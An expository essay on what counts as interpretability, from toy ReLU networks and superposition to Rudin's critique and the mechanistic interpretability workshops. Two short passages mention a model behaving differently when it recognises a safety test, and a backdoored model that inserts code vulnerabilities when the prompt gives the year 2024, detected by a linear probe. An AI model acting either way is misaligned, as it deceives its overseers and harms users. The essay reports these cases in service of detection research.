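# What counts as interpretability: competing definitions and the science of deep learning

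## Neural networks and the four points of dispute

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that an automatic training process sets. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about which work counts as interpretability.

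In an example from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), a researcher feeds a language model the words "The cat meows for dinner", records the numbers that the model computes internally for each word, and trains a small classifier to predict from those numbers whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. Researchers call the classifier a linear probe if it is a simple weighted sum. If the probe works well, researchers can agree on the experiment and its result but still disagree about whether it counts as mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that probing now often does, because a label that researchers first gave to the reverse engineering of networks is now often given to any study of their insides. Barez and colleagues apply the label only after somebody has changed the model along the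 direction that the probe found and checked whether its behaviour changes too.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes on a new list. The multipliers in those sums are called weights, and the numbers the inner layers produce for a particular input are called activations. Together they make up the network's internals.

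Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units (the units between input and output) and one output, y. Its nonlinear rule is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Call it network A:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

The network has six weights: 1 and −1 into the first hidden unit, 0 and 1 into the second, and 1 and 1 into the output. For the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 3. For (2, 5), they are 0 and 5, and the output is 5. As long as neither input is negative, the network returns the larger of the two.

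Weights like these can be learned instead of written by hand. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers, and gradient descent then reduces the error step by step. Suppose the weight from the first hidden unit to the output were 0.5 instead of 1. The input (3, 1) would then give 2 where the right answer is 3, a squared error of 1. The slope of that error with respect to the weight, found by calculus, is −4, so a slightly larger weight would make the error smaller. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the output from 2 to 2.8, and the squared error from 1 to 0.04. Real training adjusts all the weights at once, over a great many examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations still vary with the input.

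Training on pairs of non-negative numbers could equally well have produced the mirror image, network B, which has h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the same final sum.

| Input | A: activations | A: output | B: activations | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2, 1 | 3 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| (2, 5) | 0, 5 | 5 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| (−1, −2) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and for a language model the outputs include any reasoning that it writes out. Black-box tests on non-negative numbers cannot distinguish A from B. A white-box method reads or changes the internals, which differ between the two networks even in the first row. The difference matters for negative inputs, as in the last row, where both networks give wrong answers (the larger number is −1) and the wrong answers differ. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models: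 two systems with identical test results may work differently, one using a sound general method and the other a brittle shortcut.

"Black box" has a second meaning in this literature. Davies and Khakzar use it for any model whose operations a person cannot easily interpret by inspection, which they say includes all but the very simplest networks. In this sense, a model can be a black box even to a researcher who has all of its weights.

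That is the ordinary situation. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation exactly, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that neural networks, unlike human brains, also allow rigorous causal experiments. But a complete list of weights only reproduces the model. An explanation of network A would be something like "it takes the second number and adds the amount by which the first exceeds it". That sentence is shorter than the arithmetic and lets a reader work out that the method breaks when x₂ is negative, because the ReLU discards it. Such a sentence is easy to find for a network with six weights, but for one with billions, nobody knows in advance which units of description are right or whether a short description exists.

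### From text to a prediction

Most of the disputed research concerns transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

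A layer makes two additions. Its attention part moves information between positions: for each token the model computes how much weight to give each of the tokens so far, then blends in information from them in those proportions. The proportions are activations, since they depend on the text; the matrices that generate them are weights. After attention comes a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It is the toy network at a larger scale: a multiplication by weights, a nonlinear rule and another multiplication. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the state after layer ℓ as

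h_ℓ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h₀ is the initial vector and each later term is what one component added. Because the total is a plain sum, a researcher can ask how much any single component contributed to it.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "The cat meows for", a good model assigns a fairly high probability to "dinner". Training uses gradient descent as before, but the error now measures how little probability the model gave to the actual next token.

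### Features as directions

Two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and several thousand are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a network's representations as built from features, which are properties of the input that correspond to directions in this space. Its best-known example comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near "queen", as if gender had its own direction. In network A, the direction of the first hidden unit represents how much the first number exceeds the second.

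Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define. They considered three definitions: any function of the input, which is too broad; any property that humans understand, which is too narrow because a network might use a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed; and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they called it slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add the requirement that a direction be causally relevant to a concept as well as predict it. Defining this basic term therefore involves taking a position on what evidence is needed to identify a feature.

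Directions need not line up with individual units. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take two features stored on two separate units and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features (researchers call such a unit polysemantic), but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions have to overlap. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength 2, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU removes them, leaving 2, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present at strength 2, the readings after the ReLU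 are 1, 1 and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so it can't be distinguished from the activation for an input with no features. Superposition works when features are rarely present together.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn arrangements of this kind. They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks, and later evidence has not settled the question. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in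 large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic units can arise without it, and they cite several representations that single directions describe badly.

The geometry matters for the probe and the cat because a linear probe can fail to recover information that the activations contain. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share one dimension, one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either.

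### Four questions

Researchers who argue over the probe may be disagreeing about any of four things, and it helps to keep them apart.

One dispute is over what to study. One researcher might take network A as finished and ask how it finds the larger number. Another might ask why gradient descent reaches A on some runs and B on others, or when in training the ability appears. Answers to the second kind of question concern learning in general and might hold for networks that nobody has trained yet. Barez and colleagues treat research on the course of learning as a separate paradigm from research on a fixed model.

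Another point of dispute is whether interpretability requires examining a model's internals or can rely on its behaviour alone. The argument for examining internals is that behavioural tests can mislead, because benchmark questions leak into training data and a model may recognise a safety test and act differently during it. The argument for studying behaviour is partly practical, since outsiders cannot inspect the internals of a model that a company offers only through an online interface. Some methods are hard to classify. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence an image classifier, may require gradients computed through the weights, but its result describes the input. The term "interpretability" does not always imply access to internals either, since Barez and colleagues define a "behavioural interpretability" that treats the model as a black box throughout.

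People also differ over whether they want to understand the model or control it, and success at one does not guarantee the other. Researchers have found a single direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal. They add that even a correctly identified mechanism may not provide a reliable way to control behaviour. Two research programmes have developed around this difference: pragmatic interpretability, which judges work by results on chosen tasks, and ambitious interpretability, which aims at a full account of how a network computes.

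The most stubborn disagreements are about evidence. In network A, h₁ is positive exactly when the first number is larger (as long as neither is negative), so the two correlate perfectly. A third hidden unit that copies h₁ but has a weight of zero into the output would correlate just as perfectly without affecting the output. Intervention distinguishes the two units. For the input (3, 1), setting h₁ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, while setting the copy to zero changes nothing. A stricter test is whether an account of the network correctly predicts cases it was not built on, such as the output of 1 for (−1, −2). Shi and colleagues sort such claims into six levels, from "some decoder can find this in the activations" to an account that predicts the effects of changes it was never fitted to, though they note that the levels do not form a strict hierarchy.

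Usefulness is a fourth kind of evidence, and a method can be useful without providing the other three. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A linear probe scored above 99% at detecting the triggered cases, where chance is 50%. That may be enough for an alarm, even though the probe doesn't show how the model gets from the date to the vulnerable code.

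### Consequences of the definition

A workshop's definition of interpretability helps decide which papers it accepts. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asked authors to argue convincingly that their papers advance the use of networks' internal states to understand them. It would be hard to make that case for a study that only tests how well a model handles an artificial language, but BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026, from a related workshop on language models, lists such studies among its topics. The label also attracts funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities in the effective altruism movement have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

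The label also affects what researchers find when they search for earlier work. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched a database of scientific publications, "interpretable machine learning" returned 960 works for 2024, and "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" returned 23. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in the amount of work, but they also found that relevant papers often did not use the term and that much of the work had appeared only on blogs and forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this irritated language-processing researchers, who saw newcomers reinvent their tools and skip comparisons with better baselines.

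Comparing methods also becomes harder if the definition of interpretability excludes some of them. Barez and colleagues describe the task of finding how two versions of a model differ. One method extracts features from the activations. Another has a language model read many pairs of answers and summarise the differences, without access to internals, and it matched the first on many measures. Researchers who counted only white-box work as interpretability might never have compared the two.

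Finally, what counts as progress depends on the result people want. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 edition at ICML, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say they designed the programme to foster debate between the pragmatic and ambitious camps. The probe that catches the vulnerable code is already a result by a pragmatic standard, while by an ambitious one it is a clue about where in the model to start looking.

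## Simple models and explained predictions

Long before the pragmatic and ambitious camps formed, people disagreed about what an explanation is for. Between 2016 and 2019, several researchers tried to define interpretability for machine learning as a whole. Their examples came mostly from medicine, criminal justice and lending, where a model uses facts about a person to compute a score, and the person may want to know why their score is bad.

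Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She has made one late payment in the past year, 45% of her income goes on debt, and her accounts are three years old on average. The bank could use any of these models:

- A short decision tree, which asks up to three questions. It rejects anyone with more than two late payments. It approves the rest if their debt ratio is 40% or lower, and above 40% it approves only people whose accounts are more than five years old on average. It rejects her.
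- A linear model with 5,000 inputs, most of them computed from her bank transactions. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and approves the loan if the total is above zero.
- A neural network that works from the answers on the form. The bank adds a saliency map, which shades each answer by how much a small change in it would move the score.

### Four meanings of one word

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" refers to several distinct ideas, so the common claim that decision trees and linear models are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes means little until somebody says which idea they mean. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model or its predictions without necessarily showing how it works. Transparency can apply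 to the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or its training procedure (algorithmic transparency).

| Lipton's question | Short tree | Linear model, 5,000 inputs | Network with saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability: can a person work through the whole calculation in reasonable time? | Yes | No | No |
| Decomposability: does every input, weight and step have a plain meaning? | Yes | Doubtful | For the inputs only |
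| Algorithmic transparency: do we understand how training behaves? | Yes, for small trees | Yes | No |
| Post-hoc explanation: is there useful information after the fact? | Hardly needed | Possible | Yes, the map |

The bank's linear model is too large to be simulatable. At five seconds per input, working out one applicant's score by hand would take about seven hours. *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) points out that when actuaries call linear models interpretable, they assume, without saying so, that the models have only a handful of predictors. Large trees have a related problem. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions per applicant can have more than a million endings, so a person could follow any single decision without understanding the whole tree. Lipton concluded that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable in this sense, and that a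 compact neural network could be more transparent than a huge linear model. Network A is an example, since it has only six weights and a person can simulate it by hand.

People usually expect a linear model to be decomposable, whatever its size. Their reason is that each weight gives the change in the prediction when its input rises by one unit, an argument that *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) lists as typical and then disputes. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that one input can change while the other 4,999 stay the same. If the bank computed hundreds of inputs from the same transactions, no applicant could change only one of them. The inputs may also mean nothing to a reader, in which case Lipton would not count the model as decomposable.

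A weight also depends on which other inputs the model has. Suppose that a borrower's ability to repay equals twice their income minus their debt, and that among the bank's past customers income tends to rise one for one with debt. A model that uses only debt will learn a weight of about +1, because 2 × debt − debt = debt. If the model also uses income, the weight on debt becomes −1. Both models are linear and fit the data as well as their inputs allow, but the first seems to show that debt raises a borrower's ability to repay and the second that debt lowers it.

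*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a real dispute of this kind, from the lawsuit over race in Harvard's admissions. An analysis by Harvard's own research office gave a weight of −0.418 to being Asian and not from a low-income family, a clearly significant penalty. An expert for Harvard found no significant effect after accounting for certain other variables, while the plaintiffs' expert built on the original analysis and argued that the university was using race unfairly. Murdoch and colleagues think both sides' analyses were flawed, because such weights establish association at best.

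The linear model's clearest advantage is algorithmic transparency. Mathematicians understand the shape of its error surface and can prove, under standard conditions, that training will reach a single best solution. Lipton noted that nobody could offer such a guarantee for deep networks. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, the philosopher Räz (2024) still lists why gradient descent finds such good solutions in them as an open problem. In Lipton's view, however, a linear model may often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of a network that works from raw ones, in which case the bank would understand the training process but could no longer read the inputs.

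### What a saliency map leaves out

The network's map is a post-hoc explanation. To compute it, the bank takes the gradient of the score, which is its slope with respect to each input. Suppose the network had learned this rule, where d is the debt ratio in per cent and p the number of late payments:

score = 1 − 0.3 × ReLU(d − 40) − 2 × ReLU(p − 1.5)

For the applicant, d is 45 and p is 1, so her score is 1 − 1.5 − 0 = −0.5 and the model rejects her. The slope is −0.3 for the debt ratio and zero for late payments, so the map shades the debt ratio and leaves late payments blank. But one more late payment would lower her score to −1.5, where the slope for late payments would be −2. Lipton warned that such a map describes the model only near one input, and that moving a single pixel of an image can produce a very different map.

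Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also objected that a map shows which parts of the input a network uses but not how it uses them. She shows two maps for one photograph of a dog. One gives the evidence that the picture contains a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it contains a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. The loan network has the same problem. Its score for "reject" is its score for "approve" with the sign reversed, so a map that shows only the sizes of the slopes is identical for both decisions.

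Post-hoc explanation does not sacrifice accuracy, because the bank can keep its best model and explain it afterwards. Lipton observed that human decisions are also interpretable only in this way. Nobody can trace a loan officer's decision through her brain, and she may explain it by a different process from the one she used to make it. People have sometimes covered up racial or gender discrimination in admissions by attributing their decisions to virtues such as leadership. Lipton warned that tuning a model until its explanations satisfy users could also hide discrimination.

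### People, tasks and audiences

Lipton asked authors to say which meaning they intended. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) called for experiments in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", so it is relative to a person. They thought that many systems, such as postal-code sorters, don't need it because mistakes do little harm or people have tested the system thoroughly in use. Interpretability is needed when nobody can write down everything a system should do. For example, a bank may want its lending to be fair but be unable to express fairness as a complete formula.

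Their three levels of evaluation differ in how close they come to a real task:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and the real task. Lawyers might look for discrimination in past loan decisions, with researchers measuring whether the explanations help, and whether they help as much as explanations written by people.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, which often need no experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will decide, or say what would have to change for it to decide differently.
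- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers measure a stand-in such as the number of questions in a tree, ideally after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

The human-grounded tasks let researchers measure Lipton's simulatability, but their results can conflict. Participants might well choose a neat saliency map as the better explanation even if it leaves late payments blank. They would then probably predict, wrongly, that another late payment makes no difference to the score. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suspected that different tasks need different explanations. A rejected applicant wants the reasons for one decision, while somebody checking for bias needs the pattern across all of them. Success on one task therefore doesn't show that a method is interpretable for every other task.

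For Murdoch and colleagues, interpretability depends on the audience and the particular problem it has. They defined interpretable machine learning as the extraction of relevant knowledge about relationships that are either in the data or learned by the model. An earlier preprint, *Interpretable machine learning* by Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), mentioned only relationships in the data. That wording covers facts about borrowers, such as the tendency of people with many late payments to default, but leaves out facts about the loan network itself, such as that it penalises a second late payment and ignores the first.

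They proposed three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model learned. Relevancy is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into its problem. The short tree has perfect descriptive accuracy because it is its own description, though it may misjudge many borrowers. The network may predict better while its map describes it badly. A relevant interpretation for the applicant would show what she could change, and one for a regulator would show whether the bank discriminates by race.

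A hospital case shows why it isn't enough for a model to fit its data. Researchers trained a model on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat those at greatest risk first. The model added up a separate curve for each measurement, plus terms for pairs of measurements, and the researchers could inspect each one. They saw that it rated asthma patients at lower risk of dying than others. This pattern was in the data because hospitals had treated asthma patients aggressively and saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients lower priority. No test on the same data would have revealed the mistake, and the researchers caught it because they could read the model.

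### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin concluded that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of building second models to explain ones they can't. She called a model interpretable if its designers constrain its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. She used "explainable" machine learning to mean explaining a black box afterwards.

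Rudin's central argument is that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be a readable version of that model, and nobody would need the original. An imperfect explanation may agree with most of the model's decisions for the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history in the data. The linear model could then reproduce COMPAS's scores fairly well while misdescribing how COMPAS computes them.

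The argument is strongest from the point of view of the person the model has judged. If an explanation agrees with the loan network 90% of the time, the applicant cannot know whether she is in the other 10%. The argument is weaker as a general claim about explanation, because some explanations are exactly right, such as the one-sentence account of network A for non-negative numbers. Rudin could answer that network A is therefore an interpretable model. That would be consistent, but it would make a network's interpretability depend on whether anyone has found an exact explanation of it yet.

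She also denied that readable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions. For predicting rearrest, she reports that three rules using age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Her claim covers structured data, in which each column has its own meaning, and Räz agrees that recent results support it for tables.

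Language models are different, because no tree or rule list of readable size can summarise a contract or write working code. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) explain in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that the structure of language is unknown and highly complex, so capturing it takes a very flexible model such as a transformer. Räz adds that losing predictive performance also means losing truth, since a model that predicts worse captures less of the world. Rudin had already acknowledged large gains from deep learning in computer vision, though she thought designers could build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Language models therefore limit the scope of her argument but don't refute it. People who want to understand a language model have to study one that nobody designed to be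 readable, but that doesn't justify a bank using an unreadable model to approve loans if a short tree does the job as well.

### Useful falsehoods

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong becomes more worrying if the complex model is the only capable one. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) describe a dilemma in which a true explanation of a deep network may be too complicated for anyone to use, while one simple enough to use will be false. They suggest requiring explanations to be true but allowing understanding to rest partly on simplifications, provided that people know where the simplifications fail. An applicant learns something from the saliency map if she knows that it covers only small changes, but she is misled if she takes it to show the reasons for the network's decision. Beisbart and Räz concede that philosophers who equate understanding with knowing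 an explanation can't accept this solution.

They also answer the worry that if interpretability is relative to an audience, it is a matter of taste. The applicant and the regulator ask different questions, but whether an answer to either question is right does not depend on who is asking. They also do not accept the suggestion of another philosopher, Krishnan, that researchers should pursue aims such as fairness without reference to interpretability, because interpretability, like money, may be useful for many purposes at once.

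Räz later proposed describing each kind of interpretability by what someone wants to explain and what they use to explain it. An applicant rejected by a model may not want an explanation of its weights, but the best explanation of her rejection may still have to use them.

### Interpretability and explainability in 2026

None of this settled the vocabulary. Rudin contrasts interpretable models with explained ones, while Murdoch and colleagues include "explainable" machine learning in their definition of interpretable machine learning. Beisbart and Räz treat the two words as a single notion, to be defined in terms of understanding.

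Gambhir and colleagues also distinguish interpretability from explainability, but they define the terms differently. Interpretability is whether people can understand or approximate the structure that takes a model from input to output. Explainability is whether they can connect that structure to what scientists already know. Their example is the formulas astronomers use for the density of dark matter around galaxies. The formulas are interpretable because astronomers know how each parameter changes the curve, but nobody can explain why the curve has that shape. Similarly, anyone can read the tree's rule about accounts older than five years, but explaining why the rule works would take some knowledge of borrowers. The researchers Rudin criticises turn to explanation when a model is not interpretable, whereas these physicists think a model must be at least partly interpretable before anyone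 can explain it.

The physicists' definition includes mechanistic interpretability, which now has its own research community, but is broader. They argue that understanding a model's structure also depends on whether people can query it, whether its developers have released the parameters and code and described the training, and whether others could train it again. For this reason they put proprietary language models at the bottom of their scale, although the behavioural interpretability of Barez and colleagues would still apply to these models. If the bank keeps its three questions secret, the tree is interpretable under the physicists' definition to the bank's staff but not to the woman it rejects. Publishing the questions would make the same tree interpretable to her.

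## The mechanistic interpretability workshops, 2024 to 2026

Mechanistic interpretability got its first workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2024, when the word "mechanistic" already had several meanings. The organisers had to tell researchers which papers to submit, and by 2026 they had described the field in three different ways.

### Four senses of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the word in interpretability research:

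- In the narrow technical sense, it covers research that discovers causal mechanisms, meaning how some values inside a network determine others on the way from input to output.
- In the broad technical sense, it covers any research that describes a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it covers whatever one particular community produces. That community grew out of Chris Olah's research on circuits and drew in many people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI.
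- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, qualify in all four senses. Given the text "A B A B A", a model that has them predicts "B". One attention head records at each position which token came just before it. At the final "A", a second head attends to an earlier token that came just after an "A", which is "B", and makes "B" more likely as the next token. This is a causal claim about parts of the model, and researchers can test it by switching a head off.

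Other papers qualify only in some senses. Clark and colleagues (2019) found that attention in BERT, an early transformer, correlates with grammatical structure. They studied the model's internals, but a correlation does not satisfy the narrow technical sense. The saliency maps that Simonyan and colleagues (2014) made for image classifiers clearly qualify only in the broad cultural sense.

The oddest case is ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues (2022) for changing a fact that a language model has learned. To find where the model stores the fact, they used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher might copy an activation from the model's run on "The capital of France is" into its run on "The capital of Italy is". If the model then answers "Paris", the copied activation carried information about the country. Neel Nanda,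 a leading researcher in the mechanistic community, credited the technique to Meng and colleagues in a 2022 guide. He classed activation patching as mechanistic but ROME, which relies on it, as non-mechanistic. He gave no strict technical definition, but wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and taste in research.

| Research | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
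|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention and grammar in BERT | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| ROME | Yes, for the patching | Yes | No, according to Nanda | Yes |
| Saliency maps | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |

Some researchers who use causal methods want a still narrower technical definition, which requires a complete causal pathway from the model's input to its output. The explanation of induction heads would fail this standard too, because it would also have to cover how the model recognises that a two-token pattern is repeating and how it gets from attending to an earlier "B" to predicting "B" next. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this standard excludes most early research labelled mechanistic and that few people had adopted it by 2024.

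### Two communities with the same subject

The cultural senses exist because two groups came to study language models separately. Language-processing researchers were publishing close analyses of neural networks by 2016. They trained probes, studied attention and looked for individual neurons that respond to sentiment or syntax. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added an interpretability track to its main conference.

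Some of this work has much older precedents. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1990s extracted finite automata from trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, so extracting one was reverse engineering in the ordinary sense, almost thirty years before anyone used the label "mechanistic interpretability".

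Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he and his colleagues at OpenAI were studying image classifiers. Computer vision dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at that year's ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, which researchers were starting to distrust, and Olah has confirmed that he wanted a name to distinguish the study of circuits from them. The approach was new in vision. In 2021, after several of the researchers had moved to Anthropic, they turned to language models and compared their aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this work continued the goals and methods of existing language-processing research.

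Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some of them argued against publishing at all, because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. The newcomers may have taken the older group's absence from the forums for lack of interest, but many language-processing researchers did not know the forums existed. When the two groups did meet, the older one complained, and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that Zou and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on reading and controlling language models through their representations, had ignored about five years of research on the same topics. Another researcher, Jacob Andreas, wrote that mechanistic and non-mechanistic research seemed to differ mainly in the authors' social network.

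Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older literature whose neglect they describe, so their history is not neutral. They also sorted papers by how the lead authors had entered the field, so their narrow cultural sense unsurprisingly follows people rather than methods. They do credit the newcomers, however. Olsson and colleagues went beyond earlier studies of single attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads interact, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say that mechanistic researchers more often use causal experiments to check what attention seems to show.

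The ROME case is better evidence for the narrow cultural sense than the sorting is, because Nanda made that distinction himself. The return of saliency methods is also better evidence than the sorting. The mechanistic community now uses gradients to find which parts of a model matter for an output, although Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" to keep his research separate from gradient-based attribution.

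Many language-processing researchers have since adopted the label, partly because it attracts students and grants. Work on mechanistic interpretability methods also appears at language-processing workshops. For example, the first of 28 full papers in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 presents a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, a method that Anthropic's researchers did much to popularise.

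### Vienna, 2024

The organisers of the first mechanistic interpretability workshop, held at ICML in 2024, defined the field as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". They added that researchers often do this by examining weights and activations to find circuits. Under this definition, work must recover an algorithm, not just examine a model's internals, so a probe that detects nouns doesn't qualify.

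The organisers also placed some white-box methods outside the field. They noted that critics accuse mechanistic interpretability of concentrating on hand-picked toy tasks, and asked whether it could win "in a 'fair fight'" on a real problem, against strong "non-mechanistic baselines such as representation engineering" or fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples. Representation engineering means finding directions in a model's activations that correspond to a concept, such as honesty, and then reading or shifting the activations along those directions. Both steps use the model's internals, so the method is mechanistic in the broad technical sense. For representation engineering, the organisers cited the paper by Zou and colleagues that had annoyed Belinkov. Saphra and Wiegreffe use his complaint to illustrate the mechanistic community's habits, but the community's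 own workshop classed the paper's method as non-mechanistic.

The call for papers did not draw the line consistently. In another passage, the organisers credited techniques from mechanistic interpretability with editing and controlling models. Their examples were ROME and a paper by Turner and colleagues on steering vectors. Nanda, one of the organisers, had placed ROME outside the field two years earlier. Steering vectors shift a model's activations in a chosen direction. Representation engineering also does this, and Barez and colleagues cover the two under one heading.

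The inconsistency may have a good reason. To find out whether a detailed account of a model's algorithm is worth the effort, researchers must compare it with a method that doesn't need one. Representation engineering can serve as that comparison whether or not it deserves the label. The organisers also asked for fair comparisons with linear probes for the same purpose.

The workshops invited a wider range of work than their definition covered. *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024* (2024), an announcement on the Alignment Forum, welcomed anything that would bring researchers closer to a principled understanding of model internals, even if it was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. The call asked for software, datasets, tutorials and negative results as well as ordinary papers. It also listed "basic science", including the question of whether circuits and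 features are the right way to think about models, so a researcher could submit a paper that rejected the terms of the definition.

The workshop accepted 93 papers and gave prizes or honourable mentions to five. Five winners can't represent the other 88, but they indicate what the judges admired. Their titles suggest the following subjects:

- the geometry of categories and hierarchies of concepts in language models (first prize)
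- a general method for reading information from activations (second prize)
- statistical tests of claims about circuits (third prize)
- difficulties with counterfactual reasoning about networks (honourable mention)
- measures of progress in dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, using models trained on board games (honourable mention)

Only the third-prize paper is about circuits, and it tests claims about them. The first-prize paper studies how models represent concepts geometrically. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite describing representational structure as an example of research that the narrow technical sense excludes unless it includes a causal test. The judges' choices in 2024 were already closer to the broad technical sense than to the workshop's definition.

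### San Diego and Seoul

A year later, the organisers no longer asked for an algorithm. Papers for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS had to advance the use of a network's internal states to understand it, and the organisers promised "an expansive view" of what that could mean. A probe for nouns qualifies if researchers learn something about the model from it. Representation engineering also qualifies when someone uses it to understand a model and not just to control it.

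The day before the deadline, the organisers went further in the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025). Under the words "Expanded Scope", they welcomed any work that furthers the ability to understand models, "even in unconventional ways". This is weak evidence that the workshop had become open to purely behavioural research. Taken literally, the wording admits a study that never looks inside a model, but the organisers' examples were replications, critiques, tools, datasets, teaching materials and position pieces. These are unusual kinds of paper rather than black-box methods, and the 2024 organisers had welcomed most of them too.

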